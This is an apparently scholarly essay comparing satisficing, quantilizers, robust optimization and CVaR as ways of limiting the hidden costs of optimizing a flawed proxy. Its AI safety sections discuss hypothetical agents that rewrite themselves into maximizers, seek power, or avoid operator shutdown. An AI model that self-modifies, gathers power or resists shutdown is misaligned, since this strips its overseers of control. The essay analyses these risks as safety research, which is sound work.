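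A seller who follows this schedule is still maximizing, so using a threshold does not by itself show that an agent is mild. The seller must also know the probability of every offer on every future day. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until one meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

The word "satisfice" came a year later, in the sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. There Simon shifted his focus from the chooser to its surroundings, which Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. The sequel describes an animal that needs only food, which lies in small heaps on otherwise bare ground. The animal wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes to it and eats.

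This crude method can work very well. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from every point, and the animal can see three moves ahead and survive 100 moves without a meal. Each move brings about 1,000 new points into view, so it has roughly a 10% chance of revealing food. The chance that the animal sees no food in time to avoid starving is about 1 in 16,000. If it has several needs, it can meet each one when that reserve runs low, without a utility function that weighs hunger against thirst.

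The animal survives because of how food is spread over the ground. If many of the heaps were poisonous, the same method would kill it. A quantilizer depends on its base distribution in the same way.

### How people search for a good option

Simon based his account of human choice mostly on everyday experience. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested it in a laboratory at New York University. Students chose among sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so that working out an option's value took time and effort. Each set had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved three or seven operations.

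In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of what they could have had. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time and lost $7.12.

These mistakes could come from stopping early or from bad arithmetic. To tell which, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students and 1,066 choice sets. Students could change their selection at any time and were paid for whatever they had selected at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes, so their best strategy was to always select the best option they had found so far. Someone who evaluates options one by one should switch only to options of higher value. For 68 of the 76 students, the switches fitted this pattern better than 95% of random simulations did.

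Most students also stopped early if and only if they had found an option above a certain value. This value depended on the problem. For the shorter sums, it was estimated at about $9.50 with 10 options and about $15.50 with 40. A standard model of optimal search, with a fixed cost for examining each option, would not predict this rise. The rival explanation, that students examined every option but miscalculated, required implausibly large errors and still predicted better choices in large, complex sets than the students made.

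The experiment supports Simon's account of when people stop, at least for students adding up money. It also shows how much their results depend on where they start looking. Some students read the screen from top to bottom and did badly when the good options were at the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that they initially searched at random with respect to value but favored certain regions of the display. Their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

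If the order in which someone examines options can vary freely, satisficing predicts almost nothing about the final choice, because any acceptable option might come up first. Caplin and colleagues point out that choices alone can test the theory only if the search order never changes. Simon conceded that, for a chess player with several winning moves, "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined."

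### When a satisficer is a quantilizer

Suppose that the trading agent gets its options by drawing them from the base distribution, as if it asked a randomly chosen human trader for a suggestion each time. It accepts the first strategy with a proxy utility of at least 7. On each draw it has a 20% chance of getting C, D or E and an 80% chance of getting A or B, which it rejects. To end up with C, it must reject some number of suggestions, possibly none, and then draw C:

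P(C) = 0.15 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75

The same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.20 for D and 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 for E. These are the 0.2-quantilizer's probabilities, so the satisficer has the same expected proxy utility, 9, and the same guaranteed value, 7.5.

The match holds in general. If the options that meet the standard have total base probability q, the satisficer picks each such option a with probability γ(a)/q and never picks any other. In the example, any standard above 5 and up to 8 gives the 0.2-quantilizer, and any standard above 8 and up to 10 gives the 0.05-quantilizer. Values of q in between require the agent to accept some options at random. To match a 0.1-quantilizer, for instance, it should always accept D and E but accept C with probability 1/3.

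An agent that accepts 20% of suggestions needs five of them on average, which is why the quantilizer's bound is also five times the human average of hidden cost. Each suggestion has an average hidden cost of at most 0.3, so the suggestions the agent considers have a combined cost of at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on average. The agent acts on only one of them, so its expected hidden cost can't exceed 1.5. It reaches 1.5 when all the hidden cost falls on strategies that pass the standard, because the rejected suggestions then contribute nothing.

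The step from one suggestion to five follows from Wald's identity, a standard result about random sums. The identity requires only that the agent decides when to stop without knowing the next draw, so the bound also covers the moving standards that Simon described. Suppose the agent holds out for a score of 15 on its first five draws and then lowers its standard to 7. It needs about 9.7 draws on average, so its expected hidden cost is at most 9.7 times the human average. Its expected proxy utility is about 9.5 and its guaranteed value is about 6.6. The 0.2-quantilizer still does better, and Taylor's theorem implies that some quantilizer must.

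The argument also applies to the house seller. Suppose one buyer in 100 is a fraud who will never pay, and one offer in five reaches the acceptance price. Even if every fraud offers a high price, at most 5% of the offers the seller accepts will be fraudulent. Simon had the stopping rule behind this bound sixty years before Taylor, but his 1955 paper doesn't contain the bound. He had little reason to look for it, because in his example a high offer really was a good offer.

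### When the search goes straight to the top

The match depends entirely on how the satisficer comes across its options. The table keeps the standard at 7 and changes only the search.

| How the agent searches | Chance of picking C / D / E (%) | Highest probability ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the base distribution | 75 / 20 / 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Starts with the lowest score and works up | 100 / 0 / 0 | 6.7 | 6 |
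| Gives all five strategies equal chances | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 | 2.7 |
| Starts with the highest score and works down | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 | −10 |

All four agents satisfice and accept the same three strategies. The agent that considers the highest-scoring strategy first is also a maximizer. It finds that E's score of 20 exceeds the threshold of 7 and stops after one step. Stopping early doesn't protect against hidden cost, because the bound on that cost applies only to options drawn from the base distribution.

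House sellers have little control over who makes the next offer, so they may sample offers almost at random without trying to. (This would change if frauds learned the acceptance price and hurried to be first.) Simon's chess player, by contrast, starts with a move that looks promising, and a stronger player has a better sense of which moves to try first. Similarly, an AI planner that gets better at proposing high-scoring plans will move toward the last row of the table, even if its standard never changes.

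Fixing the standard is also different from fixing q. An agent that draws from the base distribution and requires a score of at least 15 will accept only E. It will need 100 draws on average, and its guaranteed value is −10. If it requires at least 21, it will search forever. Designers who don't know how often ordinary actions meet the standard don't know how much hidden cost they are risking. A designer who sets q controls this risk directly, and the standard follows from q. Simon's falling aspiration level has a similar effect if it falls quickly enough to keep searches short.

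### A satisficer may accept a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficing AI could be about as dangerous as a maximizing one. His satisficer accepts any option with a high enough expected score. If its threshold is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten.

Armstrong assumes that the expected score is at least as high when a maximizer of that score exists as when a satisficer does. So if a satisficer could meet its standard through some complicated plan, it could also do so by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. This may be much easier for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

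As readers pointed out, a satisficer that already meets its standard has no need to change, but a satisficer sometimes fails to meet its standard because it is a satisficer. One commenter, BruceyB, gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can turn it down and get 10 instead. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and have an expected total of 9, so Sally can meet her standard only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. Another commenter replied that she could instead commit to a complete strategy before the toss, but the only strategy that meets her standard is the one a maximizer would follow.

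Part of the dispute was about definitions. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is 10. Some readers preferred an agent whose score stops rising at nine paperclips, which would reject that gamble. But that agent would still maximize its capped score, so it would take endless precautions, like the agent with the pink car.

Another reader pointed out that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses among several acceptable options, and that with a good enough rule for choosing, it might be possible to build a safe one. The quantilizer's proportional sampling, proposed later, is one such rule.

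This also shows that Armstrong's argument assumes an agent that tends to find easy options first, since becoming a maximizer is attractive because it is easy. Suppose the one-in-a-million trade in which a human hands the account over to a maximizer meets the agent's standard. The standard then offers no protection, but random draws still do. A satisficer that draws from the base distribution and accepts one suggestion in five will choose the handover five times in a million, which is also the most often a 0.2-quantilizer can choose it.

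*Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it can equally approve of building a maximizer. The danger exists even without a complete rewrite, because at many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked candidate is as easy as taking a random good one. According to the page, the quantilizer makes some progress here, since it is not indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer.

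The progress is real but limited. If traders hand one trade in 100 to optimizing software, and that software scores well, the 0.2-quantilizer may do so 5% of the time. The bound on this probability also applies to each decision separately. At five in a million, an agent that makes 200,000 decisions should expect to choose the handover about once, and the proof places no limit on what the maximizer does afterward. The quantilizer rarely becomes a maximizer because people rarely do the equivalent, and it has no preference of its own for staying mild.

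### Does satisficing prevent power-seeking?

A milder agent might still tend to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result about such power-seeking that covers both satisficers and some quantilizers. They use "power-seeking" to mean moving to states from which the agent can still reach many different outcomes.

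Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and then eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require being alive.

The satisficer in the paper gives equal chances to every outcome that meets its standard, a utility of 3 in this example. If death has a utility of 0, only the two fruits pass, so Pac-Man always survives. If death has a utility of 5 or 10, death and one fruit pass, and each has a 50% chance. Survival is more likely than death in two of the six orders and never less likely. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 and equal base probabilities would choose each outcome with the same probability as the satisficer.

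The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it. A copy is a group of outcomes that can trade places with the small set without changing the full range of options. At least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one, not counting ties. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximize utility, agents that minimize it, satisficers that choose among acceptable options with equal probability, and quantilizers. A change in the utility function can redirect any of these agents from one outcome to another.

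"Most" refers to a count of rearranged utility functions, and developers don't choose utility functions by rearranging them at random. The theorem therefore gives no probability that a real system will seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli say it doesn't prove that anyone will build such a system. The case that AI threatens humanity's existence relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore pursue it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't establish instrumental convergence in the form the case requires.

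For quantilizers, the theorem also assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. That is the kind of distribution that made the household robot twitch, and nobody recommends it for safety. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture but do not prove that the result extends to other base distributions in which every option in the larger set is at least as probable as every option in the smaller one.

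A trusted base distribution could easily fail that condition. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or avoid shutdown in one of two ways, and people in its position comply 98% of the time and choose each way of avoiding shutdown 1% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double the 2% chance of avoiding shutdown, so it complies at least 96% of the time, whatever utilities the designers assign. A satisficer that draws from the same distribution has no such limit. If compliance has a utility of 0, the two alternatives have utilities of 5 and 10, and the standard is 3, the satisficer rejects compliance and keeps drawing until it gets one of the alternatives, which takes 50 draws on average.

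## Maximin and robust optimization: planning for the worst objective

Simon listed maximin among the rules that demand too much of a chooser, but the quantilizer's optimality proof depends on it. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions on maximin in the 1940s. Robust optimization, which looks for plans that still work when some of the input numbers are wrong, later grew out of that theory. If the quantilizer's cost bound already existed under another name, robust optimization is a likely place to find it.

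### Wald's rule

In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich sums up the maximin rule as assuming the worst in the face of uncertainty. The tutorial's example has three alternatives, whose payoffs depend on which of five scenarios occurs.

| Alternative | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Y | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
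| Z | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin picks X, whose value is never less than 4. It ignores how likely the scenarios are, because Wald had in mind problems where nobody knows the probabilities. The basic idea is older than Wald. In the eighteenth century, Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed minimizing the largest error in survey measurements, but admitted he had no general method for doing it.

A chooser who can randomize can get a higher worst-case average payoff than X provides. Choosing X three times in four and Y otherwise gives an average payoff of 4.75 in scenarios 3 and 4, and more in the other three. Y has the lowest worst-case payoff of all the options, but a small share of it helps because it yields 7 in scenario 3, where X yields 4.

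Randomized choice is a standard part of this theory. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* describes a game in which nature chooses a random process and a statistician chooses a decision rule, which may be randomized. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) proved the theory's main results under conditions weak enough to cover most statistical problems then in the literature.

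### From scenarios to uncertainty sets

Robust optimization applies Wald's rule to problems with many uncertain numbers. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of values those numbers might take, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across that set.

Sniedovich shows the step with a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the limits on the plan are weighted sums. If the true limits could lie anywhere in a ball around their estimates, the plan has to satisfy every possibility in the ball, which means infinitely many constraints. Researchers have therefore put much effort into finding sets of possible limits for which the problem reduces to one a computer can solve.

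In 1973 A. L. Soyster took the simplest approach, which was to assume that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. For a delivery firm whose twenty roads may each be up to ten minutes slower than usual, this means planning for all twenty delays on the same day. The plan will be safe but expensive. In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski instead used ellipsoids, rounded sets of possible values that leave out the corner where every number is at its worst.

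In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim gave the adversary a budget. With a budget of 3, the adversary can impose the full delay on three roads or half the delay on six. With a budget of 0, the plan ignores the delays, and with a budget of 20, it is the same as Soyster's. The problem remains a linear program. Bertsimas and Sim also proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric, a fairly small budget gives a high probability of protection even when more numbers are wrong than the budget allows.

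### The quantilizer as a robust linear program

In the trading example, the uncertain numbers are the hidden costs. Taylor also derived the quantilizer this way, starting from Goodhart's law. In that derivation, the proxy utility is an estimate of the true value, and its average absolute error under the base distribution is at most k. An adversary who chooses the true values will never set one above the proxy, since that would help the agent and use up some of the allowed error. The only errors left are overestimates, which are the hidden costs.

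This budget therefore allows hidden benefits without weakening the guarantee. In Carey's problem, hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because a benefit from one action offsets a harm from another. With this budget, however, k must cover the total size of the errors in both directions, which could be enormous for an agent whose ordinary actions have large good and bad effects.

The agent chooses the probabilities p, and the adversary chooses the cost function that hurts them most:

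maximize over p the minimum over c of Σ p(a) × (U(a) − c(a)), where c(a) ≥ 0 and Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ k

As before, the adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the action with the highest probability ratio, so the inner minimum is

Σ p(a)U(a) − k × max p(a)/γ(a)

which is the guaranteed value. To turn this into a linear program, let t be a number at least as large as every probability ratio:

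maximize Σ p(a)U(a) − k × t, where p(a) ≤ t × γ(a) for every action, Σ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0

For a fixed t, the constraints are the quantilizer's cap, with t in place of 1/q. With k = 0.3, the solution is t = 5 and the probabilities of the 0.2-quantilizer. So the calculation determines q, and the designers need to supply only the scores, the base distribution and the budget.

No rule can guarantee more than 7.5, as the adversary's side of the problem confirms. Suppose the adversary puts a hidden cost of 12.5 on E, 2.5 on D and 0.5 on C. The average cost under the base distribution is 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.3, which is the whole budget. C, D and E are now all worth 7.5, and A and B are worth less, so even an agent that could see these costs would get no more than 7.5. It therefore makes no difference which side commits first. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*,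 Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that the order also makes no difference for any convex set of possible rewards when the agent makes many decisions in a row.

Bertsimas and Sim's budget set has the same form. Each hidden cost has a width, the largest value it can take, which here is k/γ(a): 0.6 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 7.5 for D and 30 for E. If each action's hidden cost is a fraction z(a) of its width, the average hidden cost under the base distribution is k × Σ z(a), which is within the cost budget exactly when the fractions add up to at most 1. The quantilizer is therefore the solution to a Bertsimas–Sim problem with a budget of 1, which ordinary software could have solved in 2004.

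### How the set changes the choice

Robust optimization leads to a quantilizer only for some uncertainty sets. The table keeps the same five proxy utilities and changes only what the adversary may do. Because the guaranteed values rest on different assumptions, only those in the last three rows, where the widths are the same, can be ranked against each other.

| What the adversary may do | Best rule | Guaranteed value |
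|---|---|---|
| Put a cost of up to 10 on every strategy | Always E | 10 |
| Share a total cost of 30 among the strategies | B, C, D and E with equal chances | 3.25 |
| Put the full width k/γ(a) on every strategy | Always C | 6 |
| Share a budget of 1 among the widths, when the agent can't randomize | Always C | 6 |
| Share a budget of 1 among the widths, when the agent can randomize | 0.2-quantilizer | 7.5 |

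An equal cap on every cost does not prevent the maximizer's mistake. The worst case lowers every score by the same 10, so E still ranks highest. Raising the cap to 30 would lower E's guaranteed value to −10, but C's would be −22, so the agent would still pick E. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe earlier work on robust sequential decisions as using caps of this kind. They object that realistic proxies can have arbitrarily large errors in some situations, so no single cap covers every situation.

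A shared total makes the agent spread its choices, but without weights the agent treats E like any other strategy, because the set doesn't reflect the fact that people almost never choose E. With a total of 30, the agent picks E a quarter of the time, 25 times as often as human traders do. This rule is also a quantilizer, but its base distribution gives all five strategies equal probability.

The weights supply that information, since the γ-weighted budget allows a large hidden cost only on a strategy that people rarely choose.

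Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason to expect errors of this kind. Designers usually imagine some typical behavior and write a score that suits it. In a traffic simulation with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The designers have not checked whether that correlation holds when a car does something no human driver would.

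### When randomizing helps

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the agent can randomize, which raises the worst-case expected score by 1.5. If the agent always picks C, the adversary can target C alone. Mixing in D and E raises the average score by 1. It also reduces the worst expected loss from 2 to 1.5, because the adversary must divide the budget or leave some of the agent's choices untouched.

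Randomizing doesn't help if the adversary can apply the full width to every strategy at once. Each strategy then has a fixed worst-case value, and a mixture's value is an average of those, so it can't beat the best single strategy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, find the same pattern in sequential problems. Some deterministic policy is optimal when the uncertainty for each action is separate. When the actions available in a situation share their uncertainty, the best policy may be random.

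In the example, the advantage disappears even before the adversary can impose the maximum hidden cost on every strategy at once. With a budget of 2, the average hidden cost can reach 0.6, although each strategy's hidden cost is still capped at its width. The 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed value then falls to 6, the same as always picking C, and no mixture guarantees more.

The benefit also depends on the adversary fixing the costs without knowing which action the agent will draw. This assumption is natural when hidden costs are facts about the world that the designers overlooked, but less so when a rival firm watches the agent's orders and responds to them. If the rival could aim the whole budget at whichever strategy the agent drew, the 0.2-quantilizer would lose 4.5 on average and be left with 4.5, while an agent that always picks C would still get 6.

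Also, 7.5 is an average over many draws. If the adversary puts a cost of 30 on E, the quantilizer loses 10 on one trade in twenty and makes 8 or 10 on the others. An agent that always picks C never gets less than 6. Designers who can't accept even one very bad outcome may reasonably prefer C, but they have that option only when the list of actions is as short as this one. With a continuum of actions, as Carey pointed out, each individual action has an unlimited worst case.

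### Worst cases as penalties

The guaranteed value can also be read as the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. Statisticians use similar penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data. They have proved that, in several standard cases, optimizing with such a penalty is equivalent to optimizing against an adversary.

Lasso fits a linear model with a penalty proportional to the sum of the sizes of the model's coefficients. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that Lasso's solution also solves a robust problem in which the input data may be wrong. Suppose the errors in each input column have a combined size of at most δ. A coefficient of 3 can turn them into an error of 3δ in the prediction. In the worst case, the errors from all the columns point in the same direction, so the total extra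 error is δ times the sum of the coefficient sizes, which is Lasso's penalty.

Classifiers offer a closer parallel to the quantilizer, because the adversary there has a single limit shared across all examples. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes of examples. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), an adversary may move the training examples. Earlier robust classifiers allowed the adversary to move every example by the full amount at once, which led to overly conservative solutions. If only the total movement is limited, and no boundary separates the classes perfectly, the adversary can do its worst by using all of the movement on one example that is already on the wrong side, and this produces the standard regularization penalty. The quantilizer's adversary likewise needs only one target, the action with the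 highest probability ratio.

These equivalences were well known before Taylor's work. Xu and colleagues cite related results from as early as 1995 for other problems, and *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) has a section on the subject. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the link between robust regression and Lasso as a corollary.

Derman and colleagues extended the idea to agents. They prove that planning for the worst reward in a set is the same as subtracting a penalty equal to the largest expected loss the set allows for the agent's policy. For the quantilizer's set, the penalty is k times the highest probability ratio. Its strength is therefore a claim about the world, the average hidden cost of what people do, and designers can argue about whether the claim is true. (The KL penalty common in language-model training also has an adversary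 behind it, but the range of rewards open to that adversary depends on the agent's own policy.)

The equivalence also saves computing time. Derman and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares where both the rewards and the effects of actions were uncertain. Evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds when they solved the worst-case problem at each step, and 0.02 seconds when they used the matching penalty, which gave the same answer.

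Gadot and colleagues later derived a penalty that includes the quantilizer's as a special case. When the total error in the rewards is at most α, the agent loses, in the worst case, reward equal to α times its largest visit frequency, meaning how often it takes its most common action in any one situation. They note that the result also holds for weighted errors. For a single decision with weights γ(a) and a total weighted error of at most k, the penalty becomes k times the highest probability ratio. The proof for their learning algorithm doesn't cover this case, because it requires a smooth objective and taking the largest value makes the objective change abruptly.

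### Whether maximin is too cautious

Sniedovich's table illustrates the usual complaint about maximin. Option Z has a higher payoff than option X in three of the five scenarios, by 3, 4 and 1, and a higher average payoff. Under maximin, Z still loses to X because its worst payoff is lower by 1. Sniedovich reports that experts remain divided over how to handle even this small problem, and that criticism of Wald's maximin rule continues.

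The quantilizer also gives up value by being cautious. If the hidden cost were 0.3 on every strategy, the 0.2-quantilizer would get 8.7, less than half of the maximizer's 19.7.

Proponents of robust optimization usually reply that the caution comes from the uncertainty set, and that a better set produces a less cautious plan. Gadot and colleagues tested this in a small simulated problem. One agent prepared for a separate error in each situation and another for a total error shared across all of them. The researchers then drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors that neither agent knew about, and compared the agents' average results in the worst 5%. The agent that prepared for a shared error did better, and its results depended less on guessing the size of the error correctly.

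The reply is partly persuasive, but a smaller set protects against fewer mistakes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) narrowed its set of possible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The resulting agents did best under the worst reward of that form. Their advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy, while agents trained on the broader set lost very little.

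Taylor worries about a missing feature, since the stock-market agent's score leaves out the stability of the market. The γ-weighted set handles this case well because it isn't defined by features, so it can include any unlisted harm that human behavior rarely causes. As in Wald's rule, the costs have no probabilities, because γ describes only how often people choose each action. But if the true average harm is above k, the real cost function lies outside the set and the guarantee fails.

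### Who first used a trusted distribution

Bertsimas and Sim's method accepts any widths, including k/γ(a). The remaining question is whether anyone before 2015 had a reason to choose those widths. In operations research, a width normally expresses how far off an estimate might be, so a planner gives a larger width to a road whose travel time seems harder to predict. Taylor's widths depend on how often trusted people take an action. An action they rarely take can have a very large width even if its score looks precise.

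Later surveys of related work suggest that this was unusual, at least in research on robust sequential decisions. Gadot and colleagues write that most of that research had concerned uncertainty about the effects of actions, and that rewards with shared uncertainty had received little attention. Laidlaw and colleagues, who list quantilizers among existing remedies for flawed rewards, contrast their use of a base policy with the constant caps in the robust literature. But each survey covers a narrow field, and a similar weighting could have appeared in finance or engineering under another name.

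Since 2015, other researchers have used a trusted distribution to limit errors in the objective, with different results. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, where r is above 0, under the behavior of a base policy. Liu and colleagues then look for the policy that does best against the worst reward with that correlation. Rewards can have any scale, so they measure them in standard deviations from the base policy's average. If a policy's expected proxy reward is x, its worst expected true reward is

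r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared probability ratio under the base distribution, minus 1. It grows with every departure from the base distribution, but the quantilizer's penalty depends only on the largest ratio.

With r = 0.7, the best rule for the trading example never picks A, and picks B 39% of the time, C 39%, D 14% and E 8%. Its probability ratio rises linearly with the score, from 0 for A to 7.8 for E, whereas a quantilizer gives every strategy above its cutoff the same ratio. For a linear rule, χ² equals x² and the penalty disappears, so every reward in the set gives the same expected result. Under the original cost budget of 0.3, the linear rule has an expected proxy utility of about 8.0 and a guaranteed value of about 5.7, compared with 9 and 7.5 for the 0.2-quantilizer.

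Both sets let the adversary assign any cost to actions with zero probability under the base distribution, so both rules avoid those actions completely. The rest of the choice depends on how the designers state their trust. A limit on the average hidden cost leads to a quantilizer. The tools to derive this result existed in robust optimization more than a decade before Taylor stated that limit.

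## Distributionally robust optimization and tail averages

A robust planner lists the possible values of an uncertain number without assigning them probabilities. A planner with some statistics can instead consider a set of probability distributions, usually those near a reference distribution. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) judges each decision by its expected result under the worst distribution in that set. A quantilizer also stays near a reference distribution, and specialists in financial risk were using the same limit on how far a distribution may move from its reference more than a decade before Taylor's paper.

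### Between one distribution and all of them

A newspaper seller has to order papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. If the seller knew the distribution of demand, the best order would be the one with the highest expected profit. In practice the seller has to estimate the distribution, and the order that looks best often does so partly because of errors in the estimate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that different communities call this effect the optimizer's curse, error maximization or overfitting. It is similar to Taylor's problem but milder, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated.

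DRO protects the seller by solving

maximize over decisions the minimum over P in the set of (expected payoff under P)

If the set contains only one distribution, this is the seller's original problem. If it contains every distribution over the possible demands, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst demand, and the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization.

Herbert Scarf usually gets the credit for the first DRO model, in 1958. His seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, but these still limit how likely extreme demand can be. If the mean is 100 customers a day, Markov's inequality limits the chance of 400 or more to 25%, since a higher chance would push the mean above 100. If the seller also knows that the standard deviation is 50, then 400 is six standard deviations from the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality lowers the limit to 1 in 36. As Kuhn and colleagues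 point out, each inequality solves a small DRO problem, because it gives the worst-case probability over a set of distributions.

In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye showed how to build such a set from data. Their set contains the distributions whose mean and variance are close enough to those of a sample, and the planner can make it large enough to contain the true distribution with any desired confidence. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so later researchers used the set of all distributions within a chosen radius of a complete reference distribution, typically the record of past observations. As the record grows, the planner can shrink the radius so that the DRO solution approaches the best decision for the true distribution.

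Supporters of the worst-case criterion often cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the second might offer better odds. Kuhn and colleagues list similar findings from financial markets, insurance and rhesus macaques. These findings show the preference is common, but an expected-value reasoner could still call it a mistake.

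### Averaging the worst cases

Banks have often measured a portfolio's risk by a quantile, such as the loss they expect to exceed only 5% of the time. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three colleagues criticized this practice. Suppose a loan has a 4% chance of losing 100. Its risk by the 5% measure is 0, because it loses nothing at least 95% of the time. With two independent loans of this kind, the chance of at least one default is 7.8%, so the measured risk is 100. The measure can therefore make lending to two borrowers look riskier than lending to one, even when the bank is only spreading its money.

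Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging all the losses in the worst 5% of cases. One loan then has a risk of 80, since defaults make up four fifths of those cases. The pair has a risk of about 103, well below twice 80. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, who developed the measure, also found a convenient way to calculate it. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, gives the formula, which for the highest fraction q of a quantity X is

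CVaR = the minimum over C of C + (1/q) × E[max(0, X − C)]

In the trading example, let X be the proxy utility of a human trade and let q be 0.2. Setting C to 2 gives 13.5, setting it to 6 gives 9, and setting it to 10 gives 10.5. The minimum is 9, and any C from 5 to 8 attains it. Except for 5, these are the aspiration levels at which a satisficer who draws from the base distribution behaves like a 0.2-quantilizer. The calculation therefore gives both a suitable aspiration level and the resulting average score of 9.

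CVaR also has a second form, its dual. Artzner and colleagues set four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, one of which says that combining portfolios never adds risk. Any measure that meets all four equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. Ang, Sun and Yao, in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, call this a classical result. For CVaR, the set consists of every distribution whose probability ratio to the reference never exceeds 1/q:

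CVaR = the maximum over p of Σ p(a)X(a), where p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, Σ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0

Filling these caps from the highest value of X downward gives the maximum, as in Taylor's optimality proof. If the tail ends partway through an outcome, it includes only part of that outcome's probability, just as a quantilizer includes only part of the probability of an action on the boundary.

### Who tilts the distribution

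The quantilizer's cap, p ≤ γ/q, therefore defines the same set of distributions as the dual form of CVaR. The quantilizer is the distribution in that set with the highest expected proxy utility, which is 9, the average score of the top 20% of human trades.

The bound on hidden cost follows as well. No member of the set can have a higher expected hidden cost than the average of the costliest 20% of human trades. Those trades contribute a fifth of their average to the overall human average, and the remaining trades contribute at least zero. So

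expected hidden cost ≤ CVaR of c ≤ (human average of c)/q ≤ k/q

The second step applies Markov's inequality to a tail instead of a single threshold. The tail average can be much lower than k/q. If every strategy has a hidden cost of 0.3, the costliest 20% also average 0.3, while k/q is 1.5. Designers who could limit the tail average directly would have a tighter guarantee than Taylor's.

Each step was standard in risk theory well before 2015, so the inequality was not new. A quantilizer differs from DRO because it chooses a distribution from the set itself instead of assuming the worst one. Suppose a firm employs human traders and worries that its records are unrepresentative, so any strategy might be up to five times as common in future as in the past. In the worst distribution in this set, everyone picks A, so a DRO planner would judge the firm's staff by an expected proxy utility of 2.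 A quantilizer chooses its own distribution from the same set and gets an expected proxy utility of 9.

| q | Expected proxy utility if the agent chooses from the set | If an adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2 |

A smaller q makes the set larger. In DRO this makes the planner more cautious, but it makes a quantilizer more ambitious.

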